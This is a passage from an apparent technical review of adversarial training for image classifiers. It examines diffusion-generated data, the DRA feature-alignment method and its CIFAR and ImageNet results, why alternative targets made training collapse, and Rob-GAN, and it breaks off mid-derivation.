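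*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) then switched to a newer diffusion model, which produces better images in about 20 denoising steps. With 50 million of these images, the same architecture reached 70.69% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 42.67%, eight points above the previous record. This recipe is called DM-AT and is the baseline for DRA. The defender generates the images in advance, mixes them with real ones (commonly four generated for every real one) and trains with TRADES.

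It is a little surprising that training on generated images helps, because the diffusion model learned from the same dataset as the classifier and adds no new photographs. A plausible explanation is that a network can memorise 50,000 images but not 50 million. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this explanation. It varied the share of generated images used to train ViT-B/2, a medium-sized vision transformer with 2-by-2-pixel patches. Accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.85% with only real images, 73.77% with 90% generated images and 73.56% with only generated images. For its main results, the paper also skipped early stopping and tested the last checkpoint after at least 2,000 epochs, which would have lowered accuracy considerably if robust overfitting were still severe.

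Generated images also improve certified defences, so their benefit is unlikely to come merely from making the network harder to attack with PGD. Certified defences come with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the prediction on a given image, so a weak attack cannot inflate their scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes gains of up to eight points in certified accuracy from generated images.

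In an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, the CIFAR-10 record is 73.71%, held by a WRN-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 with 300 million generated images. The 75.28% in Bunzel's collection comes from MeanSparse, which modifies the same network after training by suppressing small deviations of its features from their mean. RobustBench now lists that version at only 73.10%, because attacks that use BPDA to get past the modification are stronger than the standard test. The highest AutoAttack accuracy for an ordinary network may be the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues report for ViT-L/2, a larger transformer, after 10,000 epochs, though that result isn't on the leaderboard.

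Progress by this route increasingly requires very large amounts of compute. *Lipschitz Thinking* puts the training compute of the 2024 record at more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their results, which predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the 2024 record. Extrapolating that far is speculative, but the projected compute explains the interest in using diffusion models for more than generating images.

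### How DRA works

DRA adds one term to the TRADES loss and leaves the rest of the recipe alone. For each training image $x$, real or generated, a training step goes as follows:

1. PGD searches for a change $\delta$ that makes the classifier's prediction on $x+\delta$ differ as much as possible from its prediction on $x$, exactly as in TRADES.
2. The adversarial image $x+\delta$ enters the classifier, which produces a feature vector $h(x+\delta)$.
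3. A copy of the clean image with Gaussian noise added enters the frozen diffusion model, which produces a feature vector $d(x+\sigma e)$.
4. A small three-layer network $m$ maps the classifier's features into the feature space of the diffusion model. The two vectors can differ in length, and their entries have no common meaning, so nobody could compare them directly.
5. The optimiser updates the classifier and $m$ together to lower

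$$L_{\text{TRADES}} - \lambda\,\cos\left(m(h(x+\delta)),\ d(x+\sigma e)\right), \qquad \lambda = 1.2$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. With this weight, raising the similarity from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.36. Huang and colleagues chose the weight from trial runs on CIFAR-100 and kept it for nearly everything else.

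DRA's important design choice is to give the classifier the attacked image and the diffusion model the clean one. The attack doesn't affect the diffusion model's features, so the classifier can match them only by producing similar features with and without the attack. TRADES has a similar aim, but it compares two outputs of the same network, which can agree because they are vague or constant. In DRA, constant features would match poorly because the diffusion model's features differ from image to image. Those features also contain more information than the ten class probabilities that TRADES compares on CIFAR-10, though some of it may not help with classification.

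For CIFAR-10 runs with more than a million generated images, Huang and colleagues take a second set of diffusion features at a random noise level and average the two similarities, which helps slightly. On ImageNet, two channels of the diffusion transformer have abnormally large activations that would dominate the cosine similarity for any image, so the researchers set those channels to zero and normalise the features before comparing them.

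After training, the defender discards the diffusion model and the mapping network $m$. This leaves an ordinary classifier with the same size and speed as one trained without DRA, so AutoAttack is a fair test of it.

DRA also adds little to training time and memory use. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training takes about 1.04 times as long and needs about 1 GB more memory per GPU. On ImageNet, it takes 1.13 times as long and needs 3 GB more. The diffusion model processes each image only once, without computing gradients, while PGD runs the classifier forwards and backwards many times. The ImageNet recipe uses three PGD steps instead of ten, which probably explains part of the larger relative increase in training time. Huang and colleagues report about two minutes per epoch for CIFAR on four H100 GPUs. At that speed, a run of 2,400 epochs takes around 80 hours, and DRA adds about three. This excludes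 the time to train the diffusion model, which DM-AT needs anyway.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Huang and colleagues trained each DRA classifier three times and report the averages. Each cell in this table gives the percentage without DRA and then with it. All classifiers were trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255. The last three columns show accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Classifier | Generated images | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 |
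|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62 → 89.18 | 78.58 → 83.55 | 55.27 → 57.71 | 62.28 → 66.10 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 → 92.32 | 86.62 → 87.90 | 63.35 → 64.09 | 66.70 → 69.19 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 → 93.17 | 88.38 → 89.42 | 67.31 → 67.86 | 70.25 → 71.77 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 92.21 → 93.26 | 88.21 → 89.54 | 66.41 → 67.68 | 70.08 → 72.52 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 → 95.13 | 91.10 → 91.74 | 71.31 → 72.03 | 72.00 → 73.68 |

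Diffusion features improve every figure. The gain at 8/255 is 2.44 points without generated images and between 0.55 and 1.27 points with them. The generated images help far more than the features do. Adding a million of them and training for longer raises the baseline from 55.27% to 63.35%, even though the network trained on them is shallower.

In a sense, the row without generated images makes DRA look better than it should, because a defender who has a diffusion model of CIFAR-10 rarely has a good reason not to generate images with it. The other rows are closer to practice.

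On CIFAR-100, DRA raised robust accuracy from 35.72% to 36.27% for WRN-28-10 and from 36.52% to 37.43% for ViT-B/2. Clean accuracy rose by about 1.5 points for both. These baselines are well below the best available. RobustBench lists 38.83% under AutoAttack for a WRN-28-10 trained with DM-AT on 50 million generated images. These results therefore don't show whether DRA still helps with a baseline that strong.

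### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues initialized ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with weights from DINOv3 instead of random weights. DINOv3 is a large model that learned from images without labels. They then trained both networks adversarially for 100 epochs, with or without 4 million generated images, using a perturbation budget of 4/255.

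| Classifier | Generated images | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_2$, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91 → 74.53 | 49.40 → 51.77 | 40.01 → 44.65 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 → 76.30 | 54.34 → 56.42 | 43.54 → 47.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.75 → 76.23 | 51.62 → 52.95 | 53.26 → 55.41 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67 → 76.86 | 54.88 → 55.53 | 50.75 → 55.81 |

The ConvNeXt results are the best evidence for DRA. With generated images, DRA added 2.08 points, several times the variation between runs (0.23 points or less). The same team trained both versions three times, so the gain can't be due to differences in code or hardware. The transformer, which started from DINOv3's weights, gained only 0.65 points. When Huang and colleagues trained the same transformer from scratch, DRA added 2.18 points, raising robust accuracy from 48.06% to 50.24%. Good initial weights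 and diffusion features may partly provide the same benefit.

### Attacks outside the training budget

In all nine comparisons in the two tables, DRA helps more against the $\ell_2$ attack than against the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in training. This is encouraging because adversarial training tends to protect best against the attack it was trained on. On ImageNet, generated images alone lowered the transformer's $\ell_2$ accuracy from 53.26% to 50.75%, but adding DRA raised it above 53.26%.

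DRA doesn't replace training on the attack a defender expects. Its best $\ell_2$ result on CIFAR-10 is 73.68%, while Wang and colleagues reached 84.86% at practically the same budget by training on $\ell_2$ attacks.

On CIFAR-10, DRA also tends to help more at 2/255 than at 8/255. Without generated images, the gain is nearly five points at 2/255, about twice the gain at 8/255. The linear probe on frozen diffusion features also did best against small changes. Perhaps the classifier gets this mild robustness from the diffusion features, but a rise in clean accuracy would also show up most clearly under weak attacks.

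### Is it robustness or better classification?

DRA looks less effective under Zhang and colleagues' division of errors. For the network trained without generated images, DRA raised clean accuracy by 4.56 points but robust accuracy by only 2.44, so the boundary error, the gap between the two accuracies, grew from 29.35% to 31.47%. With 50 million generated images and ViT-B/2, the boundary error was 23.04% before DRA and 23.10% after. In most of the CIFAR and ImageNet comparisons, the boundary error under the $\ell_\infty$ training attack stayed about the same or rose. With DRA, classifiers get more clean images right, and some of those images are still classified correctly under attack, but the share that an attacker can flip hasn't really shrunk.

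The gain can still be real. Images that a classifier has only just learned to recognise are likely to be hard ones near the decision boundary, so an attack would probably flip many of them. Wu and colleagues trained the same ViT-B/2 with several values of $\beta$, so we can check whether DRA merely trades one kind of accuracy for the other. At $\beta = 2$, their model had 95.21% clean and 71.22% robust accuracy, while the DRA version has 95.13% and 72.03%. DRA is 0.81 points more robust at almost the same clean accuracy, so it seems to improve the trade-off a little, assuming that the two teams' set-ups are otherwise comparable.

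The results are even better against the $\ell_2$ attack, where the boundary error fell by 0.8 to 1.4 points in four of the five CIFAR-10 comparisons.

### How much is half a point worth?

The CIFAR gains are often under one point when training uses many generated images. With 20 million generated images, WRN-28-10 gains 0.55 points on CIFAR-10, which means it correctly classifies 55 more of the 10,000 test images under attack. The three DRA runs in that setting differed by only a few hundredths of a point, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the gain.

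But most of the CIFAR baselines are figures from earlier papers or tests of models that other teams released, so small differences in set-up could account for part of the gain. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, for example, varying $\beta$ from 2 to 6 moved the robust accuracy of ViT-B/2 between 70.69% and 71.31%, a range nearly as wide as DRA's 0.72-point gain on the same network. Retraining WRN-28-10 with another optimiser gave 67.42% instead of 67.31%. For this reason, no single CIFAR comparison is convincing. The results are more persuasive together, because there are consistent gains across two datasets and several networks, and the better-controlled ImageNet experiments also show gains.

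The comparison with a rival method is closer. IKL, from 2024, changes the way the training loss compares two predictions and needs no diffusion features. Huang and colleagues give these CIFAR-10 figures for it:

| Setting | Method | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, no generated images | IKL | 85.31 | 57.15 | 61.86 |
| WRN-34-10, no generated images | DRA | 89.18 | 57.71 | 66.10 |
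| WRN-28-10, 20 million | IKL | 92.16 | 67.75 | 69.61 |
| WRN-28-10, 20 million | DRA | 93.17 | 67.86 | 71.77 |

With 20 million generated images, DRA leads IKL by 0.11 points at 8/255, or about 11 test images, which is too few to call a difference. A defender who cared only about robust accuracy at the training budget could therefore choose IKL and do without the diffusion features. But DRA is a point better on clean images and two points better under $\ell_2$ attack, while IKL did slightly worse than plain DM-AT on both. DRA and IKL change different parts of the loss, so combining them is an obvious thing to try.

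The best argument for DRA is that it adds little compute. Starting from the ViT-B/2 with 71.31% robust accuracy, Wu and colleagues gained 1.21 points by training three times as long. Switching to the larger ViT-L/2 gained 0.86 points, but each training step took more than three times as long, and the larger network also needs more compute to classify each image. DRA gained 0.72 points with about 4% more training time and no extra compute at classification, so a defender already running DM-AT has little reason not to add it.

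However, DRA's best CIFAR-10 result is below the leaderboard's 73.71%, Wu and colleagues' 74.97%, and even the 72.52% that the plain ViT-B/2 reached after the longer training. Nobody has shown that DRA still improves networks trained as heavily as those.

All the evidence for DRA comes from one paper, and no other group seems to have replicated or extended it. The code is public, and the most useful replication would be to train ViT-B/2 on the 50 million generated images with and without DRA, using the same code and hardware for both. At the reported speed, one pair of runs would take a little over 500 GPU-hours, and a few repeats would show whether the 0.72-point difference is real.

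## When do such features help training converge, and when do they make it fail?

Features can help training converge by getting it to a given accuracy sooner, keeping it from collapsing, or raising its final accuracy. DRA probably improves final accuracy and may also save time. But when Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model's features with those of other networks, training collapsed within a few epochs. Their explanation for the difference is plausible but largely untested.

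### Does DRA make training faster?

The comparison that comes closest to measuring speed uses WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with one million generated images. Wang and colleagues trained this network with DM-AT for 400 epochs and again for 800, and Huang and colleagues trained it with DRA for 400. The last three columns show percentage accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Epochs | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 |
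|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-AT | 400 | 91.12 | 86.62 | 63.35 | 66.70 |
| DM-AT | 800 | 91.43 | 87.17 | 63.96 | 66.72 |
| DM-AT with DRA | 400 | 92.32 | 87.90 | 64.09 | 69.19 |

At 8/255, the DRA run matches the robust accuracy of a run twice as long. The 0.13-point difference is too small to matter, since five repeats of the 400-epoch baseline varied by about 0.12 points. DRA adds about 4% to the training time, so it uses a little over half the compute of the longer run.

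We would expect this if DRA made training converge faster, but it doesn't prove that DRA does. Each figure comes from the end of a separate run, and no published curve compares accuracy during training with and without DRA. The recipe lowers the learning rate gradually over the planned length of a run, so a 400-epoch run differs from the first half of an 800-epoch run. The two baselines also differ in batch size, the number of images used for each weight update. Wang and colleagues used 512 in the shorter run and 1,024 in the longer one. Both runs therefore made about 39,000 updates, and the longer run's extra compute came from using more images per update. Measuring speed properly would require training with and without DRA at several planned lengths and comparing how long each takes to reach the same accuracy.

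Doubling the length of training raised $\ell_2$ accuracy by 0.02 points, while DRA raised it by 2.49. If DRA only sped up training, its results should resemble those of the 800-epoch baseline in every column. The $\ell_2$ difference suggests that speed isn't DRA's main effect.

Longer runs also suggest a better final result. With 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of the same network at the end of runs of different lengths:

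| Epochs | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 63.84% | 65.63% | 66.60% | 67.10% | 67.17% | 67.30% |

The last 800 epochs added only 0.20 points, so a method that only saved time would make little difference at this stage. DRA reached 67.86% in 2,400 epochs, which suggests that it does more than speed up training.

Without generated images, robust overfitting sets in early, so faster training would reach peak robust accuracy sooner but wouldn't raise it. In the 400-epoch baseline of Wang and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from 54.57% at epoch 86 to 44.89% at the end. If both figures behind DRA's 2.44-point gain without generated images describe the best checkpoint, as is standard, the gain must come from something other than speed. It is unknown whether DRA also slows the later decline.

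### Pre-trained weights as a starting point

A defender can also try to speed up training by starting from another network's weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* with a method called DeACL. They first trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network, without labels, to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. They then froze this network, the teacher, and adversarially trained a second network, the student, to reproduce its features.

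In one experiment, students that started from the teacher's weights learned faster at first than students that started from random weights, but the two ended with similar robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, it was 45.31% with the teacher's weights and 44.63% without them. Under 20 steps of PGD, it was 53.95% with them and 54.06% without.

On ImageNet, starting from the self-supervised model DINOv3 made a large difference to the result. Huang and colleagues trained the same ViT-B/16 in four ways:

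| Starting weights | DRA | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 70.69% | 48.06% |
| Random | Yes | 73.77% | 50.24% |
| DINOv3 | No | 74.67% | 54.88% |
| DINOv3 | Yes | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Starting from DINOv3's weights added 6.82 points of robust accuracy, and DRA added 2.18. If the two gains were independent, using both would reach about 57.1%. The actual result is roughly 1.5 points lower, so the gains partly overlap. A defender who can use only one would gain about three times as much from DINOv3's weights, though DINOv3 also learned from a great many other images.

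However, good starting weights don't guarantee that adversarial training works. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained six ordinary pre-trained networks on five other datasets, including photographs of car models and aircraft types. Some never learned the new task. With a budget of 4/255, a ConvNeXt from CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions) classified only 2.80% of clean car photographs correctly. Even at 1/255, clean accuracy was up to 14% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

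Ordinary fine-tuning improves accuracy on the new task from the first epoch, but with attacks at 4/255, validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on the easiest of three datasets and until after epoch 30 on the hardest. The length of this delay correlated very strongly with how much accuracy the network finally lost. Ngnawé and colleagues think that strong attacks distort the features the new task needs before the network can adapt them.

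Their remedy starts with no perturbation and increases the budget linearly to its full size. With this schedule, the same CLIP network reached 90.90% clean accuracy on the car photographs and 74.10% under attack. The weights were useful, but full-strength attacks at the start of training had prevented them from helping. The schedule doesn't always improve accuracy under attack. For one vision transformer on photographs of dogs, it raised clean accuracy from 56.40% to 70.69% but lowered accuracy under attack from 19.97% to 15.69%.

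DINOv3's weights caused no such trouble on ImageNet, possibly because ImageNet has far more training images than these smaller datasets. The loss may also matter. TRADES applies the labels to clean images, so a network can begin learning the task even while it handles attacks badly. Ngnawé and colleagues used plain adversarial training, which applies the labels only to attacked images. Nobody has tested which of these differences is responsible.

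Continuing to train the diffusion model's own weights worked less well than using the model as a target. Huang and colleagues put a classification layer on the diffusion encoder and trained the whole network adversarially on CIFAR-10 without generated images. It reached 87.77% clean and 55.76% robust accuracy, about 1.4 and 2 points below WRN-34-10 with DRA, and each epoch took 1.35 times as long. The two classifiers also differ in architecture, which may account for some of the gap.

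### Why did other targets make training collapse?

Huang and colleagues replaced DRA's diffusion target on ImageNet with features from DINOv3, CLIP or a masked autoencoder (MAE). In every case the adversarial training loss failed to fall and training collapsed within the first few epochs. Lowering the weight $\lambda$ of the alignment term from its usual 1.2 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 did not prevent the collapse.

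Their explanation is that the alignment term conflicted with adversarial training. Only the diffusion model was trained to remove noise, so features from the three other networks may depend on details that an attacker can change. A classifier given only the attacked image can't recover those details, but the alignment term still penalises it for failing to.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. At a weight of 0.1, the alignment term can raise or lower the loss by at most 0.1, while the label loss on ImageNet starts at about $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ for a classifier that guesses. It is surprising that such a small term stopped training altogether, although its gradient can still be large because the gradient of a cosine similarity grows as the vector gets shorter. DINOv3 is the most surprising case, because if the classifier started from DINOv3's weights, as in the main ImageNet experiments,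 its features should already have contained most of what it had to imitate, at least on clean images.

A problem with the set-up could also explain the collapse. Huang and colleagues corrected two abnormal channels in the ImageNet diffusion features, but they describe no similar adjustments for the substitutes, apart from lowering the weight.

DeACL shows that self-supervised features can work as targets in adversarial training. Its SimCLR teacher was not robust and was not trained to denoise, yet the student trained stably even from random weights. *ProFeAT* (2024) builds on this approach by adding small projection layers after both the robust student and its standard self-supervised teacher.

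These methods differ from DRA in ways that might have prevented a collapse. DeACL trains on CIFAR-10, and its student learns only to imitate the teacher, so there is no label loss to conflict with the imitation. Its loss also works in two steps, pulling the student's features for the clean image towards the teacher's, and the student's features for the attacked image towards the student's own features for the clean one. DRA instead compares the attacked image's features directly with the target. Zhang and colleagues found that a direct comparison gave worse results in DeACL than the two-step loss. Testing a two-step version of DRA with DINOv3 as the target would show whether the collapse comes from the features or from the way the loss uses them.

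Two losses can also come into conflict gradually. Diffusion researchers use alignment in the opposite direction, training a diffusion model to imitate a self-supervised network. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024) introduced this method (REPA) and reports faster convergence and better generated images. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) reports that switching off the alignment term after 400,000 updates gave better images than keeping it on throughout, while switching it off after 100,000 gave worse ones.

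The gradients of the alignment and denoising losses help explain this. Early in training they pointed in similar directions, so an update that improved alignment also improved denoising. Later they became perpendicular, and then pointed in partly opposite directions. A diffusion model has to learn the full detail of images, but the self-supervised features leave much of it out, so aligning with them helps at first and later constrains the model.

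Something similar could happen with DRA, which keeps its alignment term on throughout training. Its benefit levels off when $\lambda$ is too large, perhaps because the alignment term then outweighs the adversarial loss. Measuring the angle between the gradients of the two terms, or switching DRA off halfway through training, would show whether they start to conflict. If they do, a short period of alignment might be better than a long one.

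### Is denoising what makes a good target?

Huang and colleagues tested part of their explanation with a control. They trained the CIFAR-10 diffusion model's encoder from scratch as an ordinary classifier, on images with the same amount of noise, and used its features as the target. This classifier was about as accurate as a linear probe on the diffusion features. They also tried Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, without adapting it to CIFAR-10, and varied the noise level of the original target. All these runs use WRN-28-10 with one million generated images.

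| Target | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.12 | 63.35 | 66.70 |
| Noisy-image classifier | Not reported | 62.62 | Not reported |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91.59 | 63.60 | 68.73 |
| CIFAR-10 diffusion model, noise 0.05 | 92.48 | 64.30 | 68.65 |
| CIFAR-10 diffusion model, noise 0.1 (default) | 92.32 | 64.09 | 69.19 |
| CIFAR-10 diffusion model, noise 0.25 | 92.37 | 64.07 | 68.52 |
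| CIFAR-10 diffusion model, noise 0.5 | 92.11 | 63.91 | 68.43 |

Using the noisy-image classifier as the target lowered robust accuracy by 0.73 points, almost exactly as much as using the diffusion model raised it. The two targets had about the same architecture and noisy input, and their features were about equally useful for classification, so none of these properties is enough to explain DRA's success. Imitating the noisy-image classifier made the trained classifier more sensitive to medium and high frequencies, while imitating the diffusion model made it less sensitive overall, mainly to low frequencies.

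Huang and colleagues conclude that the generative training objective is critical, but the two targets also differ in other ways. The control was trained at a single noise level, while a diffusion model trains at many. A supervised classifier also tends to discard everything except the class, which the label loss already teaches. Perhaps any target with enough other information about the image would help, even if it didn't come from denoising. The SimCLR network from DeACL would be a good test, because it was trained on CIFAR-10 without labels and has already worked as a target in adversarial training.

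Stable Diffusion's result shows that the target can come from a model trained on a different dataset. At 8/255 the gain is only 0.25 points, about twice the variation between runs, so it is not very certain. Under the $\ell_2$ attack, Stable Diffusion provided about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 model's gain. It may do less well here partly because it is designed for much larger images. A general model may still help a defender who has an unusual dataset and no diffusion model for it, mostly against attacks not used in training.

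The noise level makes little difference. All four levels beat the baseline on every measure, and at 8/255 the three lowest levels differ by no more than the variation between runs. Even noise of 0.5, which hides much of a small photograph, lost only 0.18 points compared with the default. A defender therefore doesn't need to find the exact noise level that works best for a linear probe. The sweep didn't include a target without noise, so it can't show whether extracting the features requires any.

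The alignment term also works across a range of weights. For ViT-B/2 with 20 million generated images, Huang and colleagues tried weights of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. Each improved both clean and robust accuracy, and 1.2 gave the best robust accuracy. The substitute targets on ImageNet failed at a weight of 0.1, so a poorly chosen weight seems an unlikely cause of their collapse.

### What changes inside the classifier?

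If DRA gives a classifier more information, the classifier's features should reflect that. Huang and colleagues tested this by measuring the classification dimension. They keep only the top $K$ principal components of the features and measure accuracy again. The classification dimension is the smallest $K$ that preserves 99% of the original clean accuracy.

The robust dimension uses the same procedure on attacked images, with the directions still taken from clean ones. Here, adding directions helps at first and then does harm, which suggests that attacks make particular use of the less important directions. The robust dimension is the $K$ with the highest robust accuracy. For WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

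| Training | Classification dimension | Robust dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
| Adversarial training with DRA | 42 | 22 |
| DM-AT | 11 | 11 |
| DM-AT with DRA | 15 | 23 |

The averages of ten classes span at most nine directions, so a classification dimension of 14 is close to what we would expect if the network kept little besides the class. Without generated images, DRA tripled this dimension to 42. With generated images, DRA raised it only from 11 to 15 but still doubled the robust dimension. Huang and colleagues conclude that generated images concentrate the useful information in fewer directions while DRA spreads it over more, so the two help in different ways.

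Generated images lower the classification dimension and DRA raises it, yet both make the classifier more robust, so a higher dimension is not itself a sign of robustness. Some increase is also expected with DRA, because it rewards the classifier for reproducing a diffusion model's features, which requires keeping more information. The robust dimension may also be imprecise, because it is the position of a curve's maximum, and when the curve is flat, a small change in accuracy can move that position a long way.

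In another analysis, Huang and colleagues examined whether the classifier mixes its features together. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. An attacker might exploit this overlap, since changing one feature would disturb others. Superposition is hard to measure directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, following earlier work by Gorton and Lewis.

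A sparse autoencoder expands a feature vector into a longer list of numbers, here eight times as long. It keeps only the largest few (8, 16 or 32 in these experiments), sets the rest to zero and reconstructs the original vector from what remains. A low reconstruction error means that a few separate components are enough to describe each image's features, so the error measures how tangled those features are. Generated images and DRA each reduced this error on ImageNet, with similar results on CIFAR-10. With DRA, the components that were active for a given image also pointed in more distinct directions, an effect that generated images did not match.

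Features that vary along only a few directions are easy to reconstruct even if they are still entangled. This could explain the lower reconstruction error with generated images. It is a weaker explanation for DRA on CIFAR-10, where the error fell even though the information was spread over more directions. The sparse autoencoder results are therefore some evidence that DRA makes features more separate.

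These results don't show that the separation causes the robustness. DRA classifiers are also more accurate, and better classifiers might have more separated features for some other reason. A useful comparison would be with the 800-epoch baseline, which has almost the same robust accuracy as the 400-epoch DRA network. If the baseline's features were just as separated, the separation would probably be a by-product of greater robustness. If they were less separated, DRA would at least be reaching the same robustness in a different way.

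### Two other possible causes: the clean image and the class label

DRA computes its target from the clean image, so the stability of diffusion features under attack can't help directly, although Huang and colleagues consider it essential. Stability might help indirectly by making the target easier to predict from an attacked image. But part of the benefit could come just from giving the classifier a fixed, informative target that the attacker can't influence.

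DeACL shows that a clean target can help even when the teacher is not robust. Its student was trained adversarially without labels, yet it classified about 45% of attacked images correctly once it had a linear layer trained on clean images. In DRA's control, imitating the noisy-image classifier lowered robust accuracy, so a clean target is not enough by itself. The control doesn't show whether diffusion features would still help if the target didn't come from a clean image. Computing the diffusion target from the attacked image would test that, but no reported experiment does so.

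A more troublesome possibility is that the diffusion features contain the correct label. DRA's formula gives the diffusion model the label $y$ along with the noised image, and the CIFAR-10 model is the one that generates images of a chosen class for DM-AT. If the features do contain the label, DRA directly teaches the classifier the correct class for the attacked image, which TRADES doesn't do, and this may help regardless of what else the features contain.

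The noisy-image control is some evidence against this explanation. It was trained on labels, so its features should separate the classes well, but they made a poor target. However, that network had to infer the class from the image, while the diffusion model receives the class as input. Stable Diffusion was not trained on CIFAR-10's labels, but it accepts a text prompt, and Huang and colleagues do not report whether they gave it the class name. If they gave it no prompt, the label can't explain its two-point gain under the $\ell_2$ attack.

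Experiments on generated images suggest that class information can affect robust accuracy as much as DRA does. Wang and colleagues compared one million images from a diffusion model that receives a class label with one million from a model that doesn't. Robust accuracy was 63.35% with the first set and 62.45% with the second, a larger difference than DRA's entire gain in the same setting. The second set needed labels from another source, so labelling mistakes may explain part of the difference.

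Testing this for DRA would be simple. Versions of the CIFAR-10 diffusion model that take no label already exist, and Huang and colleagues used an unconditional model for their linear probe. They could repeat the 400-epoch run with such a model as the target, changing nothing else. At their reported training speed, one run would take about 53 GPU-hours.

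## Does the training stage of the generative model matter?

No published experiment seems to test directly whether an early, middle or late checkpoint of a generative model gives the most robust classifier, though an appendix could easily contain one. Indirect evidence comes from classifiers built from a generative model's weights, from generators of different quality, and from measurements of features during diffusion training. Most of this evidence concerns fully trained models or clean images.

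### Rob-GAN: turning a discriminator into a classifier

Before diffusion models, the obvious network to reuse was a GAN's discriminator, which already classifies images as real or generated. *Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) trains a discriminator with two outputs, one for whether the image is real and one for its class. Every training step uses PGD to alter the real images before they enter the discriminator, but leaves the generated images unaltered. The discriminator therefore learns to classify images under attack while the generator learns to produce them.

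Afterwards, Liu and Hsieh drop the real-or-generated task and fine-tune the discriminator purely as a classifier, on adversarial versions of both real and generated images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(f(x+\delta), y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(f(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

This step improved accuracy by a large margin. The generated images were added because, in ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gradient of the loss stayed small around training images but kept growing around test images, so the network was becoming easier to attack on images it had not seen. The generator was meant to fill in the space between the training images, which is also the idea behind DM-AT.

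Liu and Hsieh compared Rob-GAN with adversarial training of the same network without the GAN. They scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, so this table halves their perturbation budgets to match the usual scale of 0 to 1. The second dataset is a 143-class subset of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Budget | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 81.45% | 81.10% |
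| CIFAR-10 | 2.6/255 | 69.15% | 70.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.1/255 | 53.74% | 57.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.2/255 | 23.58% | 30.25% |
| ImageNet subset | None | 20.05% | 32.40% |
| ImageNet subset | 1.3/255 | 18.30% | 25.20% |
| ImageNet subset | 2.6/255 | 12.52% | 19.10% |
| ImageNet subset | 3.8/255 | 8.32% | 13.70% |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gain from Rob-GAN grows with the attack budget while clean accuracy stays the same, so Rob-GAN does seem to make the classifier harder to attack. On the ImageNet subset, the biggest gain is on clean images and the gap between clean and attacked accuracy widens, so the GAN mostly improved the ordinary accuracy of a very weak classifier.

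All these figures come from PGD. Liu and Hsieh expected other gradient attacks to give the same results, and AutoAttack did not exist until 2020. Rob-GAN is essentially adversarial training and makes no random choices at test time, so it would probably not collapse under AutoAttack as PixelDefend did under BPDA. But Mądry and colleagues' network lost three points when Croce and Hein attacked it with stronger methods. A similar loss would be almost as large as Rob-GAN's whole advantage at 5.1/255, and the two classifiers might not lose the same amount.

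We also can't tell from this comparison whether the discriminator's weights helped, because Rob-GAN differs from the baseline in both its starting weights and its extra training images. Later work on DM-AT showed that extra images alone can raise robust accuracy a lot. Separating the two effects would require training a classifier from random weights on the same real and generated images.

Liu and Hsieh also did not compare discriminators from different points in GAN training. The last one may not be the best. If the generator matched the data perfectly, real and generated images would be indistinguishable, and the discriminator would learn nothing more from trying to tell them apart. A discriminator saved earlier could have more useful features, though in Rob-GAN the later one could still learn from the class labels.

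### Does a robust discriminator make a GAN converge faster?

Rob-GAN's other claim is that the attacker helps the generator. Suppose that at step $t$ the discriminator $D$ recognises every generated image as fake, so that $D(G(z; w_t)) \approx 0$, where $w_t$ is the generator's weights. To fool it at the next step, the generator has to raise this score to about 1. If $L_D$ and $L_G$ limit how fast the discriminator's output can change with the image and the image with the generator's weights, then

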